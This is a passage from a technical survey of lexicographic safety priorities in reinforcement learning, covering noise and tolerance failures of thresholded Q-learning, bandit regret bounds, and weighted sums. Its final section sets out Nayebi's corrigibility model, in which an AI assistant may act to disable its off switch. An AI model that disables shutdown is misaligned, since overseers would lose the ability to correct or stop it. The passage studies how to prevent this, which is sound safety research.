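Two letters name each policy, so DI means direct on the way out and indirect on the way back:

| Policy | Probability of success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| II | 1.00 | 22.0 |
| ID | 0.90 | 19.9 |
| DI | 0.90 | 14.5 |
| DD | 0.81 | 12.6 |
| IT | 0.85 | 12.0 |
| TI | 0.85 | 8.5 |

Three policies meet the threshold, and DI is the correct choice because it is the fastest of them. The other three policies succeed less than 77% of the time.

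Ding trained several kinds of agent on this task, each in 20 runs of 20,000 episodes. One kind chooses a complete policy at the start of each trip and follows it to the end. It only has to estimate each policy's value and compare the estimates, so in theory it should find DI every time. With a constant learning rate of 0.01, it ended on DI in 14 of 20 runs.

The size of the noise accounts for this result. With that learning rate, the standard error of an estimated success probability is about 0.021 when the true value is 0.90 and 0.025 when it is 0.85. DI is only 0.02 above the threshold, and IT and TI are only 0.03 below it. At any given moment, the estimate for DI is therefore below the threshold about 17% of the time, and the estimates for IT and TI are each above it about 12% of the time. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, and the agent takes the fastest policy that appears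 to pass, the expected results are close to the ones Ding observed:

| Final policy | Expected runs out of 20 | Observed runs |
|---|---|---|
| DI | 12.8 | 14 |
| TI | 2.4 | 2 |
| ID | 2.2 | 2 |
| IT | 2.1 | 1 |
| II | 0.5 | 1 |
| DD | 0.1 | 0 |

With a constant learning rate, longer training would not have helped. In one run that Ding examined closely, the agent never settled. Between about episodes 8,000 and 10,000, a lucky streak lifted the estimate for DD above the threshold, although its true value is 0.07 below it.

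Moving the threshold would not have helped much either. Under the same assumptions, the best threshold between 0.85 and 0.90 gives DI only about 64% of the time. A constant learning rate of 0.001 would raise this to more than 99%, but the estimates would take about ten times as long to settle.

Ding instead reduced the learning rate gradually during training, and the agent settled on DI in its one reported run. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) describes the same remedy, with a rate that falls to zero over training so that the values stabilise.

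These experiments varied the noise but kept the threshold fixed, while Skalse and colleagues varied the tolerance at a fixed level of noise. Neither study varied both, so a designer would still need experiments that do in order to choose a tolerance for a given amount of data.

### A failure that remains without noise

Removing the noise does not always produce the right policy. The standard agent in Ding's study chooses one action at a time, as most Q-learning agents do. Another kind of agent also keeps statistics across trips, such as how often it reaches each planet. It has a single-phase version and a two-phase version that collects the statistics in separate episodes.

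The main measure in these studies is how often an agent ends on DI. But since each policy's true success probability is known, the results also show how often an agent ended below the safety threshold:

| Agent | Learning rate | Runs ending on DI | On a slower policy that meets the threshold | Below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | constant | 1 | 17 | 2 |
| Standard | decreasing | 0 | 20 | 0 |
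| Statistics, single-phase | constant | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| Statistics, single-phase | decreasing | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Statistics, two-phase | constant | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| Statistics, two-phase | decreasing | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| Complete policies | constant | 14 | 3 | 3 |

With a decreasing rate, the standard agent ended on ID in all 20 runs. It was stable and safe enough, but it took 19.9 units of time when 14.5 would have been enough.

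The agent's mistake comes from its choice at planet B. From there, flying directly succeeds 90% of the time and flying indirectly always succeeds. Both meet the threshold of 0.88, so it flies directly, which is faster. At planet A it therefore has to plan for a direct return. Flying out directly as well would reduce the overall probability of success to 0.81, so it flies out indirectly. The better plan is to fly out directly and return indirectly, but the agent can't find it because its check at B covers only the return leg.

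Q-learning relies on the Bellman equation, which builds the value of an action from the value of the best action in the next state. The threshold breaks this equation, because the best action at B now depends on how much risk the agent took to get there. Strict priority without a threshold doesn't have this problem here. The agent takes the indirect route at B because 1.00 is higher than 0.90, does the same at A, and ends up with II, which is slow but correct under that order.

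Remembering the earlier part of a trip does not fully solve the problem. The standard agent already adds up the rewards it has learned to expect from its earlier actions, but at B that total is zero for the first objective, whichever route it took. Ding and colleagues explain that the right choice also depends on the trips that never reach B, because the threshold applies to an average over all trips.

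The single-phase statistics agent includes that information and found DI in every run with a decreasing learning rate. But in a variant of the task where ID is the right policy, it failed with either kind of learning rate. Choosing among complete policies avoids the problem, but the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Ding therefore concludes the method does not scale.

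A stable result is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned the right policy. Skalse and colleagues counted the episodes until average reward stabilised on randomly generated problems with 256 or 512 states. This learning time grew more slowly than the number of objectives. The result is encouraging for speed, but the standard agent in Space Traders would also meet this stability criterion.

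### Goals the agent never reaches

Tercan and Prabhu found a class of tasks on which thresholded Q-learning fails. In these tasks, the first objective is to reach a goal, with a reward only on arrival, and the second depends on the path taken but gives the agent no reason to finish. For example, a robot might have to reach a charging station and, as a second priority, avoid rough ground on the way.

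The example is a small maze. The goal is two steps from the start, but the direct path crosses a bad tile. A four-step detour avoids it. The desired policy takes the detour and then enters the goal.

If the goal is worth 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and the threshold is 1, only the final step into the goal meets the threshold, because discounting lowers every earlier value. The agent then ignores the second objective until that step and crosses the bad tile. Without discounting, every action meets the threshold because the agent could always reach the goal later, so it has no reason to ever go there.

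A tolerance below the best action doesn't solve this. To take the detour, the agent must accept a loss of

0.99 − 0.99³ ≈ 0.0197

in the value of reaching the goal. One step from the goal, it could also bump into the outer wall and stay where it is. That delays arrival by one step and costs 0.01. Any tolerance wide enough for the detour also allows the bump, and the second objective doesn't forbid it because the agent touches no bad tile. It can therefore bump into the wall forever, each time assuming that it will enter the goal next. Tercan and Prabhu show that no tolerance produces the desired policy unless the discount factor is below about 0.62, while designers usually choose one close to 1.

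A second objective that rewards finishing quickly would stop the agent from waiting, and Tercan and Prabhu think this is why an earlier benchmark did not reveal the failure. Another problem remains in a longer maze, where four rows of bad tiles separate the start from the goal, two with a penalty of 5 and two with a penalty of 4. Avoiding any row takes two extra steps, so a sensible policy might avoid the worse rows and walk through the others. No single tolerance can produce this policy, because with discounting, a two-step delay loses more value near the goal. A tolerance wide enough to let the agent avoid the last row, which is one of the worse ones, also lets it avoid every earlier row.

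None of these failures involves noise, because the calculations use exact values, so more data would not change them. In the first maze, the Q-values do not account for the agent's later use of its tolerance, and the same is true when small risks add up over a run.

### Attempts to repair the values

The obvious remedy is to learn values that reflect what the agent will actually do. Tercan and Prabhu tried this with a version of SARSA, and the policy kept oscillating. They then tried an update that takes into account which action the second objective would select, and this led to an endless cycle:

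1. While the agent still enters the goal from the neighbouring square, bumping into the wall costs only one step, so its value rises above the threshold.
2. Bumping now counts as equal to entering, so the agent may choose it repeatedly.
3. The update takes this into account, and the value of bumping falls until it is below the threshold.
4. The agent enters the goal again, and the cycle restarts.

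A buffer around the threshold can keep these swings from changing which actions the agent chooses, but the agent's final policy then depends on the initial values.

This looks much like the unstable agent in Space Traders, although the cause is different. Reducing the learning rate can help tell the two causes apart. If noise is the only problem, the agent should then settle on the right policy. If the values themselves are inconsistent with the agent's behaviour, it may settle on a wrong policy, as the standard agent did, or keep cycling, but more slowly.

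For some tasks, Tercan and Prabhu have a fix with a convergence guarantee. If a driver has a fixed budget for tolls, for example, the agent can include the money left in its description of the current state. The two objectives can then be combined into a single reward, with a penalty for ending over budget. This works because each trip either stays within the budget or doesn't. A limit on collision probability is different because it can only be met on average over many trips.

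### Policy gradients on the same mazes

Policy-gradient methods avoid these inconsistent values because they adjust the policy directly. Tercan and Prabhu tested their cone method on a maze where the first objective was to avoid bad tiles and the second was to finish quickly. In 7 of 10 runs, the method found a policy that succeeded in at least 90 of 100 test episodes. When the first objective was to reach the goal and the second was to avoid bad tiles, it found such a policy in 4 of 10 runs.

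These results show that the method can solve tasks on which thresholded Q-learning fails, but not that it does so reliably. Six of the ten runs on the second task fell short of the 90% standard, and the training curves plotted for each task come from a single successful run. The results also measure how often the agent satisfied its objectives, not how much safety was lost in a failed run.

A third test used a tree with five levels of left or right choices, where each leaf holds a fruit with six nutritional values. The agent had to find the fruit that matched a given order of priorities and thresholds. Thresholded Q-learning failed, as did projection that only required each step not to lower the higher-priority objectives to first order. The cone method succeeded when its safety angle was set well, but the results were sensitive to that angle, which the designer has to tune instead of the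 tolerance. The averages come from only three runs.

### Learning from recorded data

*LexiSafe* tests this on recorded data, where the agent can't try an action to correct a wrong estimate. It reports fewer safety violations and better task performance than constrained methods on DSRL, a benchmark for learning safe policies from recorded data. The paper describes this result as the best "safety-compliant performance".

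A policy complies if its expected cost is within the budget κ, no matter how low a cost the first stage reached. Suppose the first stage reaches a cost of 2, the budget is 10, and the second stage ends at 9. The agent has complied, although its cost is more than four times what it had already achieved. Under strict priority this would be a clear loss on the first objective, but a comparison based on compliance would not reveal it.

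A better measure would be the change in cost between the end of the first stage and the end of the second. There is some reason to expect an increase, because the second stage retrains the same network on the assumption that it has kept what it learned about safety. The developers include the penalty on cost partly to prevent forgetting. In the published algorithm, both stages run within every training step, so measuring the change would require training the safety stage separately first.

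## Can the tolerance shrink to zero as the agent learns?

With a fixed tolerance, the delivery robot never returns to strict priority, because it keeps ignoring safety differences smaller than the tolerance however many trips it makes. A designer could instead let the tolerance shrink as the estimates improve. For a single choice based on averages, the robot eventually makes the strict-priority choice and keeps making it if the tolerance shrinks more slowly than the estimation noise. This is harder to guarantee for an agent that learns from its own estimates, and no schedule for shrinking the tolerance removes approximation error.

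### How fast the tolerance can fall

After n trips on each route, the standard error of each estimated collision probability is proportional to 1/√n. A tolerance proportional to 1/n would shrink faster than the noise, and the robot would almost always end up separating A and B. A tolerance that stayed at 2.8 standard errors would separate them about 5% of the time, however large n became. The tolerance therefore has to grow relative to the standard error, though it can do so very slowly. A common choice is

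τₙ = c · √(ln n / n)

where ln is the natural logarithm and c is a constant. Let c be 0.3. The outcome of a single trip on A or B has a variance of 0.010 × 0.990 = 0.0099, so the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of √(2 × 0.0099/n). The tolerance is √(4.5 ln n) times as large. A normal error exceeds x standard errors, in either direction, with probability at most e^(−x²/2), so the chance that noise separates A and B after n trips is at most about

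e^(−2.2 ln n) = n^(−2.2)

After n drives on each route, the chance that noise separates the two routes is below 1/n². The sum of 1/n² over all n is finite, so noise will almost certainly separate them only a finite number of times. Once the robot has driven each route 10,000 times, the chance that noise ever separates them again is below one in 10,000.

Real gaps eventually show. Suppose a route is riskier than the safest one by Δ, and the tolerance has fallen to Δ/2. For the riskier route to pass, noise would have to shift the difference by the other Δ/2, which is about as unlikely as splitting a tie. The robot has therefore resolved the gap once

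n / ln n ≥ 4c² / Δ²

For the three gaps in the earlier discussion of tie tests, this gives:

| Gap | Trips per route with the shrinking tolerance | Trips per route for a single test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | about 1.3 million | about 59,000 |
| 0.0002 | about 170 million | about 5.4 million |
| 0.0000001 | about 1,250 trillion | about 21 trillion |

The single test needs fewer trips because the designer knows the gap in advance and accepts a 5% error rate. The shrinking tolerance works for every gap, and its errors eventually stop.

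However, the tolerance is largest when the robot has the least data. After 10,000 trips per route it is 0.0091, so the robot takes C almost every time. The tolerance doesn't fall below C's gap of 0.002 until about 280,000 trips. That many trips on C cause about 560 more collisions than the same number on B. A tolerance that shrinks more slowly prolongs this period. For example, a tolerance of 0.3 divided by the fourth root of n would also treat A and B as tied, but would take about 500 million trips to fall below 0.002.

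### What the convergence theorem assumes

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues does not cover a tolerance that shrinks to zero. It states that their value-based algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, the learning rates shrink suitably, and a few other standard conditions hold. The last condition concerns the tolerance:

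0 < τ < the smallest |q(s, a) − q(s, a′)|

where q is the true value on an objective, and the minimum covers all objectives, all states and all pairs of different actions. In the supplement the tolerance may change over time, but its limit must still satisfy the condition, so it must be above zero.

The minimum presumably covers only nonzero differences, as discussed earlier, because an exact tie would otherwise rule out every τ. The proof works under this reading. It proceeds one objective at a time:

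1. No filter affects the safety updates, so the safety values converge to the true ones.
2. Once their errors are small enough, the filter keeps every action that ties for safest and removes every other action.
3. From then on, the agent learns reward values in an ordinary problem with fewer actions, so those values converge too.

The second step needs a tolerance above zero, to keep the ties, and below the smallest nonzero gap, to remove everything else. For the delivery robot, any τ between 0 and 0.002 would work. But choosing one requires knowing C's gap, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is "quite strong" because the upper limit is generally unknown in advance.

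A shrinking tolerance would avoid the need to know that limit, but Skalse and colleagues explain in their supplement why letting the tolerance go to zero isn't sufficient by itself. If it shrinks faster than the values converge, it can become and stay smaller than the remaining difference between the estimated values of two tied actions. The filter then discards one of them forever, and the agent learns its reward values from too small a set of actions. They expect a tolerance that decreases "very slowly" to work in practice.

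They also suggest linking the tolerance to how fast the Q-values are changing. They conjecture that this schedule would allow a proof of convergence with high probability, but they didn't pursue it because it would require more computation and theory.

### Why "slowly" is hard to specify

The noise in an average of independent trips shrinks at a known rate. Q-values can converge far more slowly, even without noise. Suppose the designer discounts safety by 0.99 per step, and the robot must choose between two car parks, where it will wait forever in perfect safety. Both have a true safety value of 0, but the program starts with estimates of −0.02 and −0.01. It uses a learning rate of 1/n at the nth update, which the theorem permits. The target for each update is 0.99 times the current estimate, so each update multiplies the estimate by 1 − 0.01/n.

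After n updates, the estimates have shrunk by a factor of only about n^0.01. A million updates remove about 13% of the original error, and removing half of it takes about 10³⁰ updates. With the tolerance from the delivery example, the robot treats the two car parks as tied until shortly after 10,000 updates. The tolerance then falls below the difference between the estimates and keeps shrinking faster than that difference does, so the robot never treats the car parks as tied again.

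A learning rate of n^(−0.6) also meets the theorem's conditions and removes more than 99% of the error in a million updates. But it gives recent outcomes more weight, so if outcomes are random, the noise would shrink only about as fast as n^(−0.3). The right schedule for the tolerance therefore depends on the learning rate, the discount factor and the randomness of the environment.

Whether the tolerance can shrink to zero also depends on how often the agent tries each action. In the selection procedure of Skalse and colleagues, the probability of exploring must fall to zero, but slowly enough that the agent explores infinitely often. A probability of 1/t at the tth visit to a state meets both requirements. After a million visits, the agent has explored only about 14 times, or about five times per route. If early bad luck excluded route A, the estimate for A would rest on very few trips,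 while a tolerance based on the number of visits would already have fallen to 0.0011. The tolerance should instead depend on the number of trips on the least-tried route. Even Skalse and colleagues' general form of the tolerance does not depend on the number of trips per route.

In their policy-gradient method, by contrast, the tolerance must shrink faster than every learning rate for the policy. This doesn't contradict the advice to shrink it slowly, because the tolerance in that method only leaves some room in the safety constraint and doesn't determine which actions count as tied.

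### Eventually right, at an unknown time

The shrinking tolerance gives a pointwise guarantee, meaning one that holds for each fixed problem. For any particular set of routes, the tolerance eventually falls below the smallest real gap, and from some later point the robot always chooses correctly. A uniform guarantee would give one number of trips that is enough for every set of routes, and no such number exists. After a million trips per route, the tolerance is 0.0011, so if C's collision probability were 0.0105 instead of 0.012, the robot would still take C almost every time. After 100 million trips it would choose correctly on these routes, but it would make the same mistake on routes whose gap was 0.00005.

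The robot can't tell from its data which situation it is in, as the earlier argument about tests for ties implies. Hüyük and Tekin (2019), in *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit*, call this the identifiability problem. When two options have the same expected value on the first objective, a learner can find out which is better on the second, but it can never be sure that this option is best under strict priority. So a designer can't wait for the robot to report that it has finished learning.

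However, the robot's loss on each choice is limited, whatever the true collision probabilities are. Suppose every estimated probability is within τₙ/2 of the true one. Then every route that ties for safest passes the filter, and any other route that passes is at most 2τₙ riskier. If the robot knows the rewards, it earns at least as much as it would under strict priority. After a million trips, it gives up at most about 0.0022 in safety on each choice. This limit shrinks to zero with more trips, but the losses from separate decisions still add up over a run, as they do with a fixed tolerance.

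Under strict priority, a choice that is 0.00005 riskier is wrong, whatever its reward. The shrinking tolerance guarantees nearly the best safety at every stage, but it guarantees strict priority only in the limit. Many designers will care more about keeping the loss small than about making the exact choice.

### A limit set by approximation error

If the robot's function class can't represent the true values, the tolerance should stop shrinking before it reaches zero. Take the robot that predicts collision probability from route length with a straight line. With unlimited data it gives A 0.0097, B 0.0107 and C 0.0117, although A and B truly tie. Suppose it uses the shrinking tolerance, and ignore the remaining noise:

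| Trips per route | Tolerance | Route taken |
|---|---|---|
| up to about 280,000 | above 0.002 | C |
| from about 280,000 to 1.3 million | between 0.001 and 0.002 | B |
| more than about 1.3 million | below 0.001 | A |

The robot finds the right route and then abandons it. From then on it earns 5 instead of 9, however much data it collects.

More generally, suppose every learned value can be wrong by up to Λ even with unlimited data. The estimates for two tied actions can then differ by 2Λ, so the tolerance must stay at or above 2Λ to guarantee that they are treated as tied. With a tolerance of 2Λ, the filter is guaranteed to remove an action only if its true gap exceeds 4Λ, and smaller gaps may never be detected. The designer usually doesn't know Λ, so deciding where the tolerance should stop shrinking is as hard as choosing a fixed tolerance.

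Skalse and colleagues' convergence theorem for their policy-gradient method has a similar limitation. The final policy is lexicographically optimal only to within a constant for each objective, and these constants depend on how well the networks can represent policies and values. For one version of the method, the constants go to zero as the networks become infinitely wide, but only under further conditions, including that the value networks can represent the true values exactly.

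### Guarantees after a finite number of choices

The simplest setting with guarantees for a finite amount of data is the multi-armed bandit. In each round the agent picks one of several options, called arms, and observes a random reward. Its actions don't affect later rounds. The delivery robot's choice among three routes is a bandit with three arms. Researchers usually measure performance by regret, which is the total expected reward the agent loses over T rounds by not always picking the best arm. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round goes to zero.

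Hüyük and Tekin study bandits with a lexicographic order. If the agent already knows the expected reward of the best arm on every objective, their algorithm keeps the arms whose averages are within

√(4 ln N / N)

of the known values, where N is the number of times it has tried the arm. This is a shrinking tolerance with the same shape as the robot's, measured from a known value instead of an estimated one. The expected regret then stays below a fixed limit however many rounds the agent plays.

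Without such knowledge, their algorithm builds a confidence interval around each estimate and treats arms as equal on an objective if a chain of overlapping intervals connects them. As with the earlier series of roads, a long chain can connect arms with quite different values. The algorithm therefore keeps exploring until every interval in the leading chain on the first objective is narrower than a chosen width ε.

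Reaching a precision of ε takes about 1/ε² rounds, and afterwards the agent can lose an amount proportional to ε in every round, or to εT over all T planned rounds. The losses from these two phases balance when ε is T^(−1/3), which gives a regret of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. The tolerance is therefore smaller when more rounds are planned, but it doesn't change during them.

In their main experiments, Hüyük and Tekin used wider settings because the theoretical one needs too much initial exploration. They ran 100,000 rounds with three arms:

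| Arm | Expected reward, first objective | Expected reward, second objective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

Arm 1 is the right choice, and arm 3 is the one the agent may wrongly prefer. With ε at about 0.32, the regret on the first objective was 9,820 out of a possible 10,000, so the agent picked arm 3 about 98% of the time. With ε at 0.1, the regret fell to 764. The algorithm that knew the best expected rewards had a regret of only 12. Without that prior knowledge, regret was much higher even though the gap was 0.1, fifty times C's gap.

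The T^(2/3) result also uses a lenient measure of regret, which counts a loss on the second objective only if the chosen arm ties exactly with the best arm on the first. When the robot takes C, for example, the measure adds 0.002 to its safety regret and leaves its reward regret unchanged. Xue, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Trade-offs*, point out that this measure fails when there are infinitely many arms. An agent that optimises only the first objective may get closer and closer to the best arm without ever tying with it exactly, in which case its measured regret on every other objective is zero.

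### Assuming a limit on the exchange rate

*Multiple Trade-offs* counts the loss on every objective in every round and still reduces the regret to order d√T, where d is the number of features that describe an arm. To achieve this, the algorithm relies on an assumption about the environment. For two objectives, it states that for every arm a,

(reward of a) − (reward of the best arm) ≤ λ × (safety of the best arm − safety of a)

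where the best arm is the one that strict priority selects. Giving up one unit of safety can therefore gain at most λ units of reward. For the delivery robot, λ must be at least 5,500 because of route C. This is the same figure as the price of risk for a whole policy, but it now limits what the environment can offer.

The assumption keeps the algorithm from discarding the right arm. Early on, C still passes the safety filter. If the robot then eliminated routes for low reward, it would remove B and could be left with C when the safety estimates improved. The remedy is to use a wider margin for reward. Xue, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Lower Bound*, use the same margin, which is easy to derive:

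1. Suppose every estimate is within w of the true value, and an arm passes the safety filter if its estimate is at most 2w below the highest.
2. An arm that passes is then truly at most 4w less safe than the best arm.
3. By the assumption, it can earn at most 4λw more.
4. Errors in the two reward estimates can add another 2w, so a margin of (2 + 4λ)w on reward never removes the best arm.

These algorithms put all objectives on a similar scale. If the robot divides its rewards by 20, so that they lie between 0 and 1, then C's advantage over B is 0.55 and λ is 275. When w is 0.0005, C can only just pass the safety filter. The reward margin is then 1,102 × 0.0005, or about 0.551, which is barely enough to keep B.

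When λ is known, the proof that no test can separate a tie from every possible gap also no longer applies. That proof compares a world where A and B tie with one where B is riskier by a tiny δ. But B earns 4 units more than A, so under the assumption, if B is riskier, the difference must be at least 4/5,500, or about 0.0007. The robot only has to tell a tie from a gap of that size, which takes about 420,000 trips per route by the earlier formula. The assumption excludes the near-ties that make strict priority unstable, where a negligible difference in safety comes with a large difference in reward.

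A large enough λ exists in any problem with finitely many arms, because an arm that ties with the best one on safety can't earn more, and every other arm has a nonzero safety gap. But λ can be enormous. If C's collision probability were 0.0100001, λ would have to be at least 110 million in the robot's original units. To know how large λ must be, a designer must already know something about the smallest gaps that matter.

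The regret bounds show the cost. In *Beyond the Lower Bound*, the regret on objective i after t rounds with K arms is at most of order

(1 + λ + … + λ^(i−1)) × √(Kt)

again ignoring logarithmic factors. The multiplier is 1 for safety, whatever λ is. For reward it is 1 + λ, or 276 for the rescaled delivery problem, and a third objective would have a multiplier of about 76,000. As near-ties become closer, the guarantee for safety remains intact while the guarantees for everything below it become useless.

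*Beyond the Lower Bound* also gives an algorithm that doesn't need λ. It eliminates arms on the first objective until a known number remain, then moves to the next objective. For the robot, the algorithm would need to know in advance that exactly two routes tie for safest. Xue and colleagues compare this requirement to the usual assumption in single-objective problems that the best arm is unique. The comparison understates how strong the requirement is, because with one objective it makes no difference which of two tied arms the agent picks, while here the number of ties determines whether reward has any influence.

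In their experiments with ten arms, three objectives and 10,000 rounds, both algorithms had lower regret than Hüyük and Tekin's algorithm. The arms included exact ties, but the smallest nonzero gap on the first objective was 0.1, so the experiments did not include difficult near-ties.

Hüyük and Tekin had asked whether an agent without prior knowledge could achieve regret of order √T. These results don't settle the question, because the algorithms receive either λ or the number of ties. Xue and colleagues list removing the need for λ as future work.

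### Sequences of decisions

Xue, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards*, extend this approach to agents that make a sequence of decisions. They assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features. Any finite problem satisfies this assumption if each state-action pair has its own feature. They also assume that the limit λ holds in every state and at every step.

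At each decision, their algorithm starts with all actions and a wide margin. If some action is too uncertain for the current margin, the agent takes it to learn more. Otherwise it filters the actions by each objective in turn, halves the margin and repeats, until the uncertainty of every remaining action is at most 1/√K, where K is the planned number of episodes. This is a shrinking tolerance with a guarantee for finite data, which Skalse and colleagues did not have, though under stronger assumptions. With H steps per episode, the regret on objective i is at most of order

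(1 + λ + … + λ^(i−1)) × dH²√K

The bound is far from practical. With 100 states, three actions and ten steps per episode, d is 300 and dH² is 30,000. Without constants and logarithmic factors, the bound on the average safety loss falls to 0.01 only after about nine trillion episodes. This is a worst-case bound, so actual learning may be much faster.

If the linear model is only accurate to within ε, the bound gains a second term, and the average loss per episode is then of order

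dH²/√K + ε · dH²

multiplied by the same factor in λ. More episodes reduce the first term but not the second. They are equal when K is 1/ε², so with an ε of 0.001 the guarantee improves little after the first million episodes. This is the limit set by approximation error again, now with an explicit size.

Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits*, return to single decisions, but with arms that are matrices. Such arms can describe pairs, such as a flight and a hotel. If the matrices have d₁ rows and d₂ columns, and the unknown parameters have rank at most r, the regret on objective i is at most of order

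(1 + w + … + w^(i−1)) × √m × (d₁ + d₂) × r × √T

where m is the number of objectives and w has the same role as λ. When w is zero, the priority order adds no penalty. But then no arm can earn more than the best one on any lower objective, so the objectives never conflict and the agent has nothing to gain by giving up safety.

A designer who knows λ can also use a simpler method, a weighted sum of reward and safety. If giving up one unit of safety never gains more than λ units of reward, weighting safety more than λ times as heavily as reward selects the same action as strict priority.

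## Can a large finite weight replace strict priority?

A large enough finite weight can replace strict priority in a finite problem with known values. For the delivery robot, any weight above 5,500 units of reward per collision selects route B, as strict priority does. But the weight required depends on the environment, and if the robot has only estimates, the weight multiplies their errors.

### How large the weight must be

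Let the robot give each route the score

score = reward − w × collision probability

and take the route with the highest score. B beats A at every w, because it is equally safe and earns 4 units more. B beats C when w is above 11/0.002 = 5,500, which is also the shadow price of a tolerance on these routes.

In any other finite problem, the weight has to exceed the largest ratio of reward gained to safety lost when switching from the option that strict priority selects to another option. This ratio is the exchange-rate limit λ from the bandit algorithms, and it is finite when there are finitely many options. A designer who doesn't know the ratios can use the largest possible reward gain divided by the smallest nonzero safety gap, since this is at least as large as any of the ratios.

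This weight leads to the same choice as strict priority but may not produce the same full ranking. C earns 15 units more than A, so A outranks C only when w is above 7,500. With a weight of 6,000, the robot takes B, but if B closes it switches to C, whereas under strict priority it would switch to A.

The rule also covers sequences of decisions, because a finite Markov decision process has only finitely many deterministic policies. Randomised policies can have arbitrarily small safety gaps, but the rule still holds. For example, taking C on a share p of trips adds 0.002p to the risk and 11p to the reward, so the ratio is 5,500 whatever p is.

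### Weights for linear programs

Operations researchers worked this out for linear programs, in which the objectives and the constraints are all linear. Sherali and Soyster (1983), in *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming*, proved that every linear program with ranked objectives has a set of weights for which the weighted sum has exactly the same optimal solutions. ("Preemptive" is their field's word for strict priority.)

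Suitable weights provably exist, but they aren't easy to choose. According to *Exact Lexicographic Scheduling and Approximate Rescheduling* (2018), the standard method for m objectives gives objective i the weight B^(m−i), where B is "sufficiently large". In the paper's tests, a B of 2 was enough on the instances that the solver finished in time, but there is no guarantee that it will be enough for another instance.

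*Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) gives an explicit figure. If all coefficients are whole numbers, the recipe works for any base N with

N ≥ 3 × Δ × L

Here L is the largest sum of absolute coefficients in any one objective, and Δ is the largest absolute determinant of any square block of the constraint matrix. This weight works for all constraint limits at once, such as a cap on how many trips may use B, whereas earlier weights depended on those limits.

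If the robot chooses what share of its trips to send down each route, and collision probability is measured in units of 0.002, then A, B and C have collision probabilities of 5, 5 and 6. Δ is then 1, L is 5 + 9 + 20 = 34, and N is 102. This weight equals 102 units of reward per 0.002 of collision probability, or 51,000 per collision, about nine times what the robot needs to choose B. The extra weight is useful if the company caps B at, say, 60% of trips. Strict priority then sends the rest down A, but a weight of 6,000 would send them down C. A weight of 51,000 gives the same result as strict priority under every cap.

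The weights grow as powers of the base as objectives are added. With five objectives and a base of 102, the first objective has a weight of about 108 million and the last has a weight of 1. 32-bit floating-point numbers near 108 million are 8 apart, so rounding can erase a difference of 3 units in the last objective when the computer adds up the score.

### Why no weight works everywhere

No finite weight reproduces strict priority in every environment. At a weight of one million, a route with a collision probability of 0.01001 and a reward of 20 scores higher than B, because its extra risk subtracts 10 units and its extra reward adds 11. The robot then accepts ten extra collisions per million trips, which strict priority forbids. A larger weight fails in the same way when the gap in collision probability is smaller, and that gap can be arbitrarily small.

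Shakerinava and colleagues concede only that a single reward may suffice in known, fixed environments. In their path-planning problem, a finite penalty on risk leads to the same shortcut through the unsafe region as a constraint does.

A finite weight can also fail to match strict priority when the trade-off between reward and safety is nonlinear. Suppose the robot can drive B slightly faster. At a speed setting v, the collision probability is 0.010 + v² and the reward is 9 + v. Strict priority keeps v at zero. The weighted robot maximises v − wv², so it sets v to 1/(2w), which is above zero for every finite w. This happens because the ratio of reward gained to safety lost is 1/v, which grows without limit as v shrinks. At a weight of 10,000, though, the extra collision probability is only 2.5 in a billion, and few designers would object to that.

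### What a weight does to noise

After 10,000 trips on each route, the difference between the estimates for A and B has a standard deviation of about 0.0014. A weight of 10,000 turns this into about 14 units of reward, while the true scores differ by 4. A therefore scores higher than B about 39% of the time when the robot compares just those two.

With all three routes open and the rewards known, the choices are:

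| Weight | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 19% | 45% | 37% | 12.3 |
| 10,000 | 32% | 52% | 16% | 9.5 |
| 100,000 | 47% | 50% | 3% | 7.4 |
| Strict priority | 49% | 49% | 2% | 7.3 |

A larger weight keeps the robot off C more reliably but makes the choice between A and B closer to random, because the 4 units that separate them count for less. No weight raises B's share above about 52%. On the same data, a tolerance of 0.001 gives B a 66% share, with fewer mistakes in both directions. The tolerance ignores small differences between estimates that the weight would multiply.

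The weight does better than strict priority as data accumulate. Under strict comparison, A and B stay at an even split. Their weighted scores differ by 4, so at a weight of 10,000, a million trips on each route reduce A's share against B to about 0.2%.

The number of trips needed grows with the square of the weight. For A to beat B at most 5% of the time, the robot needs about 335,000 trips per route at a weight of 10,000 and about 33 million at 100,000. At a weight of 7,500, B leads both rivals by 4 units, which balances the two errors, and about 200,000 trips are enough. With a well-chosen tolerance, about 67,000 were enough.

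Approximation error is worse. With the straight-line estimates from unlimited data, the robot takes C at any weight below 7,500 and A at any weight above it. It never takes B, because B's reward of 9 is below the average of A's and C's rewards, while its estimated risk is halfway between theirs. With a tolerance between 0.001 and 0.002 instead of a weight, the robot did take B.

### Five values in one sum

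The most developed proposal for a safety order built from finite weights comes from Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. In the basic model, an AI assistant can act at once, which disables its off switch, or shut itself down, or propose an action and wait. If it waits, a person tells it to go ahead or to stop. Five utilities score the round:

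| Utility | Value |
|---|---|
| 1. Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting or shutting down |
| 2. Switch access | minus the change in the expected chance that the off switch works |
| 3. Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, otherwise −1 |
| 4. Low impact | minus the average change in how well a set of other goals could be met, from −1 to 0 |
| 5. Task reward | between −B and B |

The assistant maximises the sum of the five after multiplying each by its weight, from α₁ for deference down to α₅ for the task. Nayebi calls this lexicographic because the weights must decrease and must also keep certain distances:

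α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅ / c

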